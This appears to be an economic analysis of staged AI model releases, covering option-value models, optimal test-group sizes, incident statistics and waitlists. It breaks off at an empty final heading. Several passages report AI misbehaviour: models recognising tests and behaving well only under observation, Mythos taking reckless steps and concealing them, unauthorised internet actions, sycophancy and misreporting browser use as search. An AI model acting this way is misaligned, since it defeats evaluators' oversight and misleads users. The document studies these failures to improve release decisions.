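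The working paper also considers an "unprotected innovator", whose product may suddenly become worthless when somebody else launches a better one. This risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate. Adding a 50% yearly rate of sudden obsolescence to the first row of the table lowers the required ratio from 2 to about 1.21. A steady decline at a similar rate lowers it further, to about 1.04, because a declining project is unlikely to become much more valuable while the investor waits, whereas a project at risk of sudden obsolescence still could.

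In this theory, waiting only lets the investor watch a value rise and fall, and that value is equally visible to investors and non-investors. The theory leaves out the possibility of learning that the project is dangerous.

### What an irreversible step gives up

Environmental economists reached a related result in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) concluded that some restriction of developments that permanently damage nature is generally efficient when their costs are uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*,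 Fisher (1997) admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had made this mistake.

These analysts left out what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, which is the expected gain from being able to respond to what one learns before acting. Anyone who takes an irreversible step loses this value, because they can no longer change the decision when they learn more.

Suppose the AI model in the worked example would bring the same benefit and the same possible harm in each of two periods. Nobody can withdraw it after release, but the laboratory's own tests during the first period are as informative as the limited phase was. If the laboratory waits and acts on the tests, the second period is worth 56 on average. If it waits but ignores the tests, the second period is worth 20. The quasi-option value is the difference, 36. Releasing the model one period early would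 gain only 20, so the laboratory should wait.

The 36 is the same value of information as before, now counted as the loss from acting too soon. Adding it to the value of the tests would count it twice.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even though quasi-option value is never negative. The published version of *Quasi-Option Value* (1987), by Fisher and Michael Hanemann, attributes an earlier dispute to confusion between quasi-option value and the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. If early release gained 50 instead of 20, the laboratory should release the model early and accept the loss of 36.

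Fisher argued in 1997 that quasi-option value was equivalent to the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's book. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* disputes his proof and splits Dixit and Pindyck's option value into quasi-option value and the benefit of postponement itself, which exists even without uncertainty. Staged access can provide both, since a delay also gives people time to repair their software, as with Mythos Preview.

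Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time whatever the planner decides. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning", and the assumption matters a great deal for AI.

### Learning that comes with time

The best-known economic argument for adopting AI slowly depends on learning about its risks independently of how widely it is used. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster strikes at an unknown date, and every sector using the technology at that point suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability. Some of those sectors can go back to the old technology, but the rest cannot.

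Acemoglu and Lensman ask what a planner should do, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's benefits and harms. The planner should switch a sector to the new technology when

gain this year > *m* × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck

*m* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if it will ever happen, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers *m*, so the right-hand side shrinks and the planner allows more sectors to adopt, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is slow at first and typically speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster will happen.

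The case for delay depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology everywhere as soon as it was better than the old one.

The paper's numerical example assumes a 20% initial probability of disaster. If a disaster is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The new technology starts out as good as the old one, which improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. At 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

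A more promising technology should spread more slowly only when its potential damage is large. That damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, and most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

The 40-year figure depends heavily on the inputs. If the new technology were 50% better than the old one from the start, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula would give full adoption after about 29 years. If the two technologies started out equally good, but a disaster arrived after 2 years on average instead of 20, full adoption would take between 11 and 12 years. They stress that these values are hugely uncertain.

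The example also gives little support to short previews. The OpenAI and Google previews lasted 13 days. At the example's rate of learning, 13 days without a disaster would lower the probability from 20% to 19.97%. A preview that short is worth having only if the laboratory learns from something other than time passing without a disaster.

Laboratories also don't choose their first users as the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would. Anthropic began with companies whose software almost everybody depends on, because they had the most to repair. In the simple version of the model, every sector gains equally from the new technology, so the planner has no such reason to favour any of them.

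Acemoglu and Lensman defend treating learning as independent of adoption by arguing that many misuses can be "gradually recognized without widespread adoption". They acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first, but they leave that possibility to future work.

### Learning that comes from use

If people discover a technology's harms only by using it, they learn nothing about those harms during a pause. Pindyck had already made a similar point about investment, in a study that uses nuclear power stations as its example. He distinguished two sources of uncertainty about a project's cost. The prices of labour and materials change whether or not the firm builds, which gives it a reason to wait. But the firm can find out how much work the project needs only by doing some of it, which gives it a reason to start.

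*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. Gans calls the two kinds of learning "lab learning" and "learning by doing" (earlier called learning by use). In the first period of his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely to release an AI technology, from nobody (*x* = 0) to everybody (*x* = 1). Full release brings a benefit *B* in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage *D*, which is larger than *B*. Partial release brings a proportional share of both. The probability of harm is *m*, and the planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor *d*.

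With learning by use, if the technology is harmful, the planner discovers this in the first period with probability *x*, the share of users who have access. Release to 30% of users therefore gives a 30% chance of discovering the harm. With lab learning, that probability is a fixed number *L*, however many people use the technology. Neither kind of learning produces false alarms. In the second period the planner chooses again, and can withdraw the technology if release is reversible but can only add users if it is irreversible.

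The table again uses a benefit of 100 and damage of 400, with *d* = 1 and *L* = 0.6. Its limits follow from the payoffs in Gans (2024), a draft of the paper. The paper itself misprints two of those payoffs.

| Learning | Is release reversible? | Release to everyone now if *m* is at most | For higher *m* | Never release if *m* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By use | Yes | 40% | Never release | 40% |
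| By use | No | 14% | Release to some | 29% |
| Lab | Yes | 25% | Wait and test | 45% |
| Lab | No | 17% | Wait and test | 45% |

If learning comes from use, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 30% should release the technology to everyone at once when release is reversible, and never release it when release is irreversible. If learning comes from the lab, the planner should wait and test.

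**Learning by use, reversible release.** Releasing to everyone is worth *B* − *mD* in the first period. By the second period the planner knows whether the technology is harmful and keeps it only if it is not, which is worth *d*(1 − *m*)*B*. The sum is positive when

*m* ≤ (1 + *d*)*B*/(*D* + *dB*)

which is 40% here. (The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would make it 67%.) Without learning, release would stop being worthwhile at 25%. At 30%, the first period loses 20 on average, but the second gains 70. Even a planner who expects the technology to do more harm than good may therefore want everyone to use it for a while. Releasing it to only some people is never best in this case, because half the users would bring half the benefit and only half the chance of finding the harm.

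**Learning by use, irreversible release.** A wider release is now more likely to reveal the harm, but leaves more people stuck with it. The total payoff is

(*x* + *d*)(*B* − *mD*) + *dmx*(1 − *x*)(*D* − *B*)

The second term is the value of learning. It is zero if nobody has the technology, because nobody would discover anything, and zero if everybody has it, because the discovery would come too late to protect anyone. The best share of users is

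*x* = ½ + (*B* − *mD*)/(2*dm*(*D* − *B*))

or everyone, if this comes to more than 1. At a probability of harm of 20%, the planner should release to two-thirds of users. At 25%, the share is one half. Above about 29%, even the best partial release loses more than it gains. The exact limit is *B*/(*D* − *kd*(*D* − *B*)), where *k* = (√(1 + *d*) − √*d*)². The draft's limit works out at 33%, where its own payoff is negative.

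**Lab learning, reversible release.** The tests continue whether or not the public has the technology, so delaying a technology that is worth releasing gains nothing. The planner should release it if *m* is below *B*/*D*, or 25%. Above that, the planner should wait for the tests and release only if they find nothing.

**Lab learning, irreversible release.** This case is closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's. Releasing now gains *B* − *mD* in the first period but gives up a quasi-option value of *dmL*(*D* − *B*). The planner should release now only if *m* is at most *B*/(*D* + *dL*(*D* − *B*)), which is about 17%. In the two-period example above, the probability is 20%, slightly above this threshold, so the planner should wait.

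Real laboratories learn from both their own tests and public use. If the planner can do both and release is reversible, releasing to everyone at once is best up to a probability of harm of about 36%, instead of 40%. If the tests caught 90% of harmful technologies instead of 60%, the limit would fall to 27%, barely above the 25% that applies when use teaches nothing extra. The argument for learning from public use therefore depends on how much the laboratory's own tests miss.

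Smaller damage would reduce all these disagreements. If safeguards halved the damage to 200, releasing to everyone at once would be best in all four cases, even with a 30% probability of harm. In this model, a laboratory that can build good safeguards quickly has much less need to know which kind of learning it faces.

### Hosted models, open weights and lasting harm

Gans expects lab learning to work well when a product behaves in use much as it does in tests, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A test can show that an AI model writes good school essays, but not whether pupils will give up learning or find new ways to learn. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, gives worker replacement as another harm that is hard to assess before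 a product reaches the market.

Laboratory tests can reveal a model's dangerous abilities, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview showed. Without public use, it is harder to learn how often criminals would succeed with a public version and how often safeguards would get in the way of honest users.

For harms of this second kind, a model on the laboratory's own servers fits the reversible case with learning by use. That case favours early release to everyone and is the strongest economic argument against long previews of hosted models. It assumes that the laboratory will notice the harm and then withdraw the model. In practice, the first period lasts until the laboratory notices the harm. If good monitoring makes that period short compared with the model's useful life, the second period should count for more. If the second period counts nine times as much as the first, the limit in the example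 rises from 40% to 77%. If misuse goes unnoticed for most of the model's life, the second period counts for little, and the limit falls towards 25%.

Hosting a model does not make all of its effects reversible, though. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that once schools rely on ChatGPT, that reliance may be impossible to undo, even if it harms learning. In a Project Syndicate commentary, Gans (2024) calls on policymakers to look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

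Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. It also rules out the partial release that would be optimal in Gans's model, because a developer cannot give the weights to two-thirds of the world and keep them from the rest. If the probability of harm is 20%, publishing immediately is worth 40 over the two periods, while waiting and testing is worth 56. Hosting the model for everyone in the first period, then publishing the weights only if no harm appears, is worth 100.

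Stability AI planned something similar for Stable Diffusion before the weights leaked. But the figure of 100 is too optimistic, because users of a hosted model cannot freely retrain it. Public use of the hosted version would not reveal what people could do after removing its safeguards, so the laboratory would have to test that itself, as the Middlebury researchers did with GPT-2. If those tests are unreliable, Economic Policy's summary offers little help, concluding that "you may just have to take a risk on AI".

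Some harms, such as the theft of hospital records, continue after a laboratory has withdrawn the model. In Gans's reversible case, withdrawing the technology prevents new damage in the second period, but the first period's damage still counts in full. A harm that continues for years therefore makes *D* larger. With a 20% probability of harm and lab tests that catch 60% of harmful models, holding a hosted model back for testing becomes better than releasing it to everyone once *D* exceeds about 770.

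Lasting harm can also justify a small preview, if the first users reveal a larger share of the problems than their share of use. Suppose a preview with 5% of eventual use raises the chance of catching a harmful model from 60% to 90%. If the damage is 400, the preview is worth 75, while releasing the hosted model to everyone is worth 100. If the damage is 900, the preview is worth 60, waiting and testing is worth 16, and releasing to everyone is worth nothing. But if 5% of use reveals only 5% of the problems that the tests miss, as in Gans's model, the preview is worth about 15, slightly less than waiting.

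## How many users should the first stage admit, and what can they reveal?

In Gans's model, a preview's users reveal only their share of the problems. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that a developer learns the most from the first users, and calculate how many it should admit.

### The best size for a test group

The economic model has two periods, one developer and *N* identical households. In the first period, the developer sells its AI system to *n* households. Each user benefits but may also harm everybody else, for example through fraud or false information. Use during this period may reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it, and withdrawal prevents further harm.

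The chance of learning something in the first period is

(*n*/*k*)^*a*

where *k* is the number of users that guarantees an answer, and *a*, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how the chance grows with the group. If *a* is 0.5, a quarter of *k* gives a one-half chance. If *a* is close to 0, almost any group will do. If *a* is close to 1, each user adds about as much as the one before, as in Gans's model. When *k* is the whole population and *a* is 0.5, 5% of users have a 22% chance of revealing the harm.

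The expected harm during the test simply rises in proportion to *n*. To find the best group, we need three more quantities:

- *c* is the expected net loss from each first-period user, meaning the harm to everyone minus the benefit to the user. It is positive whenever testing is worth considering, because a system that looks beneficial on average can go to everyone at once.
- *G* is the expected gain per household in the second period from deciding with the test results in hand. Results that would lead to withdrawal count as zero.
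- *w* is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

A test group of *n* users is then worth

*wNG*(*n*/*k*)^*a* − *cn*

The first term is the chance of learning multiplied by the later gain to all *N* households, and the second is the loss during the test. If the test reveals nothing, the system still looks harmful and nobody gets it in the second period, so there is nothing else to add. The group should grow until one more user costs as much as he or she contributes, which happens at

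*n*/*k* = (*aLN*/*k*)^(1/(1 − *a*)), where *L* = *wG*/*c*

or at *n* = *k* if the formula gives more than 1, since users beyond *k* add harm without adding information. *L* compares the later gain per household with the present loss per tester.

Suppose there are a million households, 100,000 users would guarantee an answer, and *a* is 0.5. If *L* is 0.1, the formula gives 0.5² = 0.25, so the developer should admit 25,000 users. If *L* is 0.2, it gives 1, and the developer should admit all 100,000. Doubling *L* quadruples the number of users. No laboratory can estimate *L* to within a factor of two, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for setting the exact number of users. It does show that a more dangerous system calls for a smaller test, because admitting each tester risks more harm.

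In this model some testing is always worthwhile, however dangerous the system looks, because the learning curve starts out vertical, making the very first users almost infinitely informative. Suppose instead that each user has the same small chance *q* of producing the decisive evidence. The first user then contributes *qwNG* and costs *c*, so testing is worthwhile only if *LNq* is greater than 1. With *L* at 0.1, use by the whole population would have to produce that evidence more than ten times on average. If the evidence is rarer than that, the developer should not test at all. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a fixed cost of testing would create a range of systems that a developer should neither test nor release.

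### Why the developer's group is larger

In the paper's first two propositions, a planner releases the system to everybody at once if the benefit to a user is at least as large as the expected harm to the whole population, and otherwise tests it on a group of the size given above. A developer follows the same rule but counts only the harm that falls on itself. It still counts the whole benefit, because it charges users everything the system is worth to them.

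The next table shows how much the two can differ. It assumes a benefit of 100 per user, a 20% chance that the system is harmful, a test that either shows whether it is harmful or reveals nothing, and equal weight on the two periods. As before, *a* is 0.5 and *k* is a tenth of the population. The developer bears a tenth of the harm.

| Harm per user, if the system is harmful | Planner's first stage | Developer's first stage |
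|---|---|---|
| 400 | Everyone | Everyone |
| 4,000 | 3.3% of households | Everyone |
| 10,000 | 0.4% of households | 10% of households |

In the middle row the expected harm is 800 per user, so the planner tests. The developer expects to bear only 80 of that, which is less than the 100 it charges, so it releases the system to everyone. In the last row both test, but an extra tester costs the planner a net 1,900 and the developer only 100. The developer's test group is 23 times as large as the planner's, and would be larger if *k* did not cap it.

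Guerreiro and colleagues give two more reasons for the gap. First, the developer expects more from the second period because it would keep selling some systems that the planner would withdraw. In the first row, for example, the planner would withdraw a harmful system to avoid a harm of 400, while the developer would keep selling it, collecting 100 and bearing 40 of the harm. Second, they assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than society is. Later in the paper, this optimism makes taxes on harm a less effective remedy.

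In this model, a developer may admit many testers because it ignores most of the harm they do, so a big test group doesn't prove that the developer is careful.

In the paper, a developer that suffers nothing from the harm never tests, and one that suffers as much as one ordinary household hardly ever does. Laboratories have held models back all the same, presumably because they bear more than one household's share of the harm or because the people who run them care about other households. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real case of voluntary testing, and recall that people often found the idea implausible when they first presented the paper.

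In their model, everyone sees the test results, whereas Anthropic's partners in Glasswing at first had to keep their findings confidential. According to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, Anthropic later let them share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public.

### What a clean record rules out

The learning curve in the paper is an assumption, but one can be calculated for harms that occur as separate incidents. If each user has a probability *p* of causing or suffering an incident, independently of the others, the chance that *n* users have none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A preview in which *n* users had no incidents therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/*n*.

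| Users without an incident | Highest rate still possible | Incidents this could mean among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

A laboratory that admits fifty users, roughly the number of organisations in Glasswing's first two months, can rule out only very common problems. To rule out a harm that affects one user in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 users, and many people would call access on that scale a public release. If the laboratory notices only half of the incidents, it needs twice as many users.

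This conflicts with Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, under which greater danger calls for a smaller test. A small test will almost certainly miss a danger that comes from a rare event.

Growing in steps eases the conflict. If *n* users have had no incidents and the laboratory then admits ten times as many, it should expect at most about 30 incidents at the next stage, because 3/*n* × 10*n* = 30. The figure is the same for a step from 50 users to 500 or from 5 million to 50 million. Going straight from 50 to 50 million could bring 3 million incidents. For fraud or bad medical advice, a limit of 30 per step may be tolerable. For a harm such as an engineered epidemic, even one incident is too many, so no schedule of user numbers makes the release safe.

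In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures for reducing large-scale risks. One was staged release, which meant starting with few users and applications and widening access as monitoring increased confidence in the model's safety. The researchers' list of eight priority measures included outside audits before release and the reporting of safety incidents, but not staged release. They based the list on how strongly the experts agreed that a measure would work and how often they included it among their ten favourites.

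That result is weak evidence against staging. Only a quarter of the invited experts replied, and 8% of respondents worked in industry. Respondents also had to assume that a competent regulator would oversee every measure, and the survey predates the 2026 previews. Incident reporting also complements staging, because the 3/*n* rule only works if somebody notices the incidents and tells the laboratory.

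### Conversations, near misses and replays

The rule counts independent observations, and what qualifies as one depends on the harm. Each conversation is roughly one observation of how often a model makes things up or deletes the wrong file, so a few thousand busy users can supply millions. But each person is only one observation of how often people set out to misuse the model, however much they type. A preview of a given size can therefore reveal far more about failures than about misuse. Even for failures, a thousand similar requests from one company reveal less than a thousand from different companies.

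Laboratories can also learn more from a small sample by estimating how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model refuses it during testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model may answer safely throughout a small beta test and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Because a model's answers vary, it may refuse a question a hundred times and then answer it on the next attempt. The team estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each question, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value.

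A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an ordinary test of 900 questions with no harmful answers would give no estimate. The method assumes that later questions resemble the test questions and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues distinguish between a beta test that misleads because it is small, which their method addresses, and one that misleads because its users differ from later ones, which their method does not address.

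OpenAI has found a way to test a model for some purposes without new users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write it instead. AI graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

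OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares replays with the company's standard tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. Among 13 cases in which the true rate of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the standard tests in 7. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service.

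Their sample also shows how optimistic the 3/*n* rule is. With about 700,000 messages, the rule would exclude any rate above roughly 0.4 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues set their limit at 2.9 in 100,000, because they relied on their audit to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only after ten cases and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays.

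This is lab learning that draws on past learning by use. It causes little delay and exposes nobody to the new model. If it works as well as these results suggest, it can reveal much of what a first stage of ordinary users could reveal about everyday failures, which makes such a stage worth less to a laboratory. It cannot show how people will change their behaviour once they have a more capable model, because the old conversations took place without it.

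Replays and real use can also help when a model behaves better in ordinary tests than in real work. The 3/*n* rule assumes that a model misbehaves as often under observation as it will later. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of a system with a 50% chance of being one that inserts security flaws into 1% of its code. If it passes 1,000 tests, that chance falls below 1 in 20,000. But if it can tell tests from real work and behaves well only in tests, passing them is no evidence that it will write safe code in real work. They compare this to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests.

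Current models can easily recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, and it labelled 99–100% of the standard tests as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. This shows that the model can tell the difference, but doesn't prove that it acts on it. Evaluators also can't measure recognition simply by counting how often a model mentions being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found far fewer such remarks than with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's own documentation cautioned that fewer remarks need not mean less recognition.

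### Who the first users are

Every calculation so far assumes that the first users are a random sample of the later ones, which is not true of an invitation-only preview. If one in 10,000 members of the public would try to commit a crime with the model, a random sample of 300,000 people would contain about 30 such users. A group of 300,000 vetted professionals may contain none, and its clean record does not show how common such users are among the public, however many professionals are admitted.

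A criminal who gets through the checks also has good reason to wait. If he misuses the model during the preview, he could lose his access and lead the laboratory to strengthen its safeguards. After the wide release, he can do the same thing among millions of other users. Even a preview that admits some attackers by mistake will therefore tend to understate misuse.

Some harms also depend on how many people use the model. A few thousand pupils with an AI tutor do not change how schools set homework, and a few hundred applicants with AI-written letters do not overwhelm an employer. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. If harm instead grew with the square of that number, a preview with 5% of users would show only 0.25% of the eventual harm.

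Vetting selects trustworthy users, who do less damage than average ones, so *c* is smaller and the formula would give a larger first stage. But it also excludes the people whose behaviour the laboratory most needs to learn about. The paper's model doesn't capture this trade-off because it assumes identical households.

For other questions, a selected group is much more informative than a random one. Glasswing's partners had skilled staff, valuable code and strong reasons to search it. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Fifty ordinary customers would have learned much less about what the model could do at its best. A few dozen selected users may be enough to guarantee an answer to that question.

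The reports of enthusiastic first users still need checking. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* says that during the first weeks of internal use, some users claimed Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions, but these claims did not hold up. In Anthropic's search of open-source software, outside security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in severity. About 91% were real, but only 62% were that severe.

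Laboratories can't expect real attackers to volunteer for tests, so they use substitutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three methods for assessing weapons and hacking risks. Automated tests are broad and repeatable but poor at capturing how people try something, fail and adjust, which experts playing the attacker can do. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model than with other tools, such as an internet search. None of these methods shows how many people will try to misuse a model, or how persistently.

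### Failures that tests had missed

The best-documented failure of a limited phase involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model excessively eager to please. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release the update on the basis of the test and trial results.

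By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious, and the next day the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Even a trial with a hundred times as many users would probably have supported the same wrong decision. The trial measured users' approval, for example through thumbs-up ratings, and people tend to approve of flattery. More users would only have made that measurement more precise. OpenAI suspects that using the same ratings as a training signal helped cause the problem. None of its pre-release tests tracked flattery specifically, so the most useful evidence came from a handful of experts with a vague complaint.

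The case also supports Gans's argument for early release when a laboratory can reverse it. Public use exposed the fault within three days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update because it hosted the model. But it could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI drew a different lesson and planned to add, in some cases, an "alpha" phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers may describe problems that ratings hide, though people who sign up to criticise a model are probably not the ones most at risk from its flattery.

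In another failure, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and found no other new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated audit detected it when they later used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, so the method would have caught it before release. However, this is only one success, the fault was fairly common, and the same method badly underestimated how common it would be in GPT-5.4.

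A laboratory's own employees are often the real first stage of access. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* records that, in testing and early internal use, Anthropic's staff saw the model occasionally take reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and that earlier versions sometimes seemed to conceal having done so. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Staff use therefore exposed problems while Anthropic could still change the model. Anthropic reported that monitoring of internal use later caught rare failures of Mythos 5.1 too.

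Neither tests nor staff found every problem. On 4 August 2026, eight weeks after the launch of Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the model was running without its cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Most customers do not use the model under these conditions, but a trusted security team might get similar access.

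Finding such events requires reading many records. After four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet from what should have been closed tests, Anthropic searched its test records for others. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million records that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. People can miss the evidence a preview produces, so the option premium should include the cost of reading the records.

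### Misuse that tests had missed

Limited phases have produced much less evidence about misuse. Anthropic's account of Glasswing's first weeks describes what partners found and how slowly people could repair it, and reports no misuse by the partners. One would expect that from banks and software companies, and it doesn't help estimate what criminals would do with the same model.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that staging can work better when the first stage is open to ordinary people. It concerns AI video generators, which people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. The paper argues that a developer who hosts a generator first can spot new kinds of abuse and retrain the model before publishing its weights. The argument is convincing, but few results support it, because developers of popular open-weight video generators rarely report on these risks or what they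 did about them.

The clearest figures on misuse that tests had missed come from full public release. In OpenAI's standard tests, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both produced no extremist content, but Williams and colleagues found that the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 2 messages in 100,000 between the two models. It rose again from 0.8 to 4.6 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the tests again did not detect the increase. For help with violent wrongdoing, the failure rate in tests rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in real use fell by almost half.

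A rate of 0.1 in 100,000 is one message in a million, so the first extremism figure rests on very few cases. The figures also count what the model wrote, whatever the user's purpose, and exclude business customers and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI use their data. People planning a crime may well be among those who refused. Still, at GPT-5.1's rate, a preview would have needed about 150,000 messages, from ordinary users rather than vetted companies, to have a 95% chance of containing even one example.

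A preview is worth less if vetted users never reveal some kinds of misuse. In the worked example, the limited phase caught 60% of harmful models, which made the information worth 36. If half of harmful models are dangerous only because of misuse that vetted users never reveal, the phase catches 30% of all harmful models, the information is worth 18, and staging is worth 28 after its cost. Keeping the model in-house for more tests was worth 26 in the same example, so most of the advantage of admitting outside users is gone.

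## What does a waitlist reveal about demand?

A limited phase can also answer commercial questions. Before a laboratory rents computing capacity and sets its prices, it would like to know how many people want a model, how heavily they will use it and what they will pay. A waitlist seems like an easy way to find out because it provides a count of the people who sign up.

A laboratory may make people queue because it cannot serve them all, because it wants to learn about demand, or because it fears what they might do with the model. From outside, these queues look the same, since people fill in a form and wait for an email. But they should differ in other ways:

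| | Scarce capacity | Learning about demand | Caution about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in first? | Paying customers, or anyone in turn | Likely customers | People the laboratory has checked |
| Would paying more help? | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| What ends the queue? | More computing capacity | A decision on prices and plans | Better safeguards or reassuring tests |
| What remains afterwards? | Usage caps | Changing prices and allowances | Blocked topics |

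### Waitlists from 2020 to 2023

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 but put developers on a waitlist. It removed the waitlist 17 months later, saying that progress on its safeguards had made this possible (OpenAI, 2021).

OpenAI was also cautious with its image generator DALL-E 2. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) says that 200 artists, researchers and trusted users got it first. From April 2022 OpenAI added 1,000 people a week, then opened a paid beta to more than a million, and dropped the waitlist in September. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), by the start of the beta in July the company had changed its safeguards to reject uploaded photographs of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, partly because of what it had learned from the first users.

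The beta was still a big jump. If OpenAI kept to 1,000 people a week until July, it had about 15,000 users when it began inviting a million more. By the 3/*n* rule, zero incidents among 15,000 users would still have been consistent with about 200 among the next million.

Capacity seems to have been the main reason for the GPT-4 queue in March 2023. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got the model on the first day, with a usage cap, and only developers who wanted to build it into their own software had to wait. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, promised to admit them gradually "to balance capacity with demand". In July, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* opened access to every developer with a record of successful payments. OpenAI planned to admit new developers by the end of the month, then raise usage limits as computing capacity allowed. It gave no safety reason for the timing.

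Microsoft's motives for the Bing Chat queue, which began in February 2023, are harder to separate. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet* quotes the executive Yusuf Mehdi, who said the preview was meant to "test, learn, and improve". He also said people could get in sooner by making Bing and Microsoft's Edge browser their defaults and installing the Bing app, which he explained as a way to "optimize the initial experience". But Windows Central also valued each percentage point of the search market at $2 billion a year, which suggests that Microsoft may have been using the queue to gain market share.

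Rules for skipping a waitlist are good evidence of what a company wants from a limited phase. OpenAI gave developers who contributed tests of GPT-4 priority access to the model, according to a thread on its developer forum, *GPT-4 is here! OpenAI's newest language model*.

The Bing preview exposed faults. Fortune (2023) recalled that such chatbots sometimes insisted that false information was correct or tried to persuade users to leave their spouses. Even so, almost anyone could get access by mid-March, and in May Microsoft formally ended the waitlist, thanking customers for their "adoption, engagement and feedback".

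### What a sign-up measures

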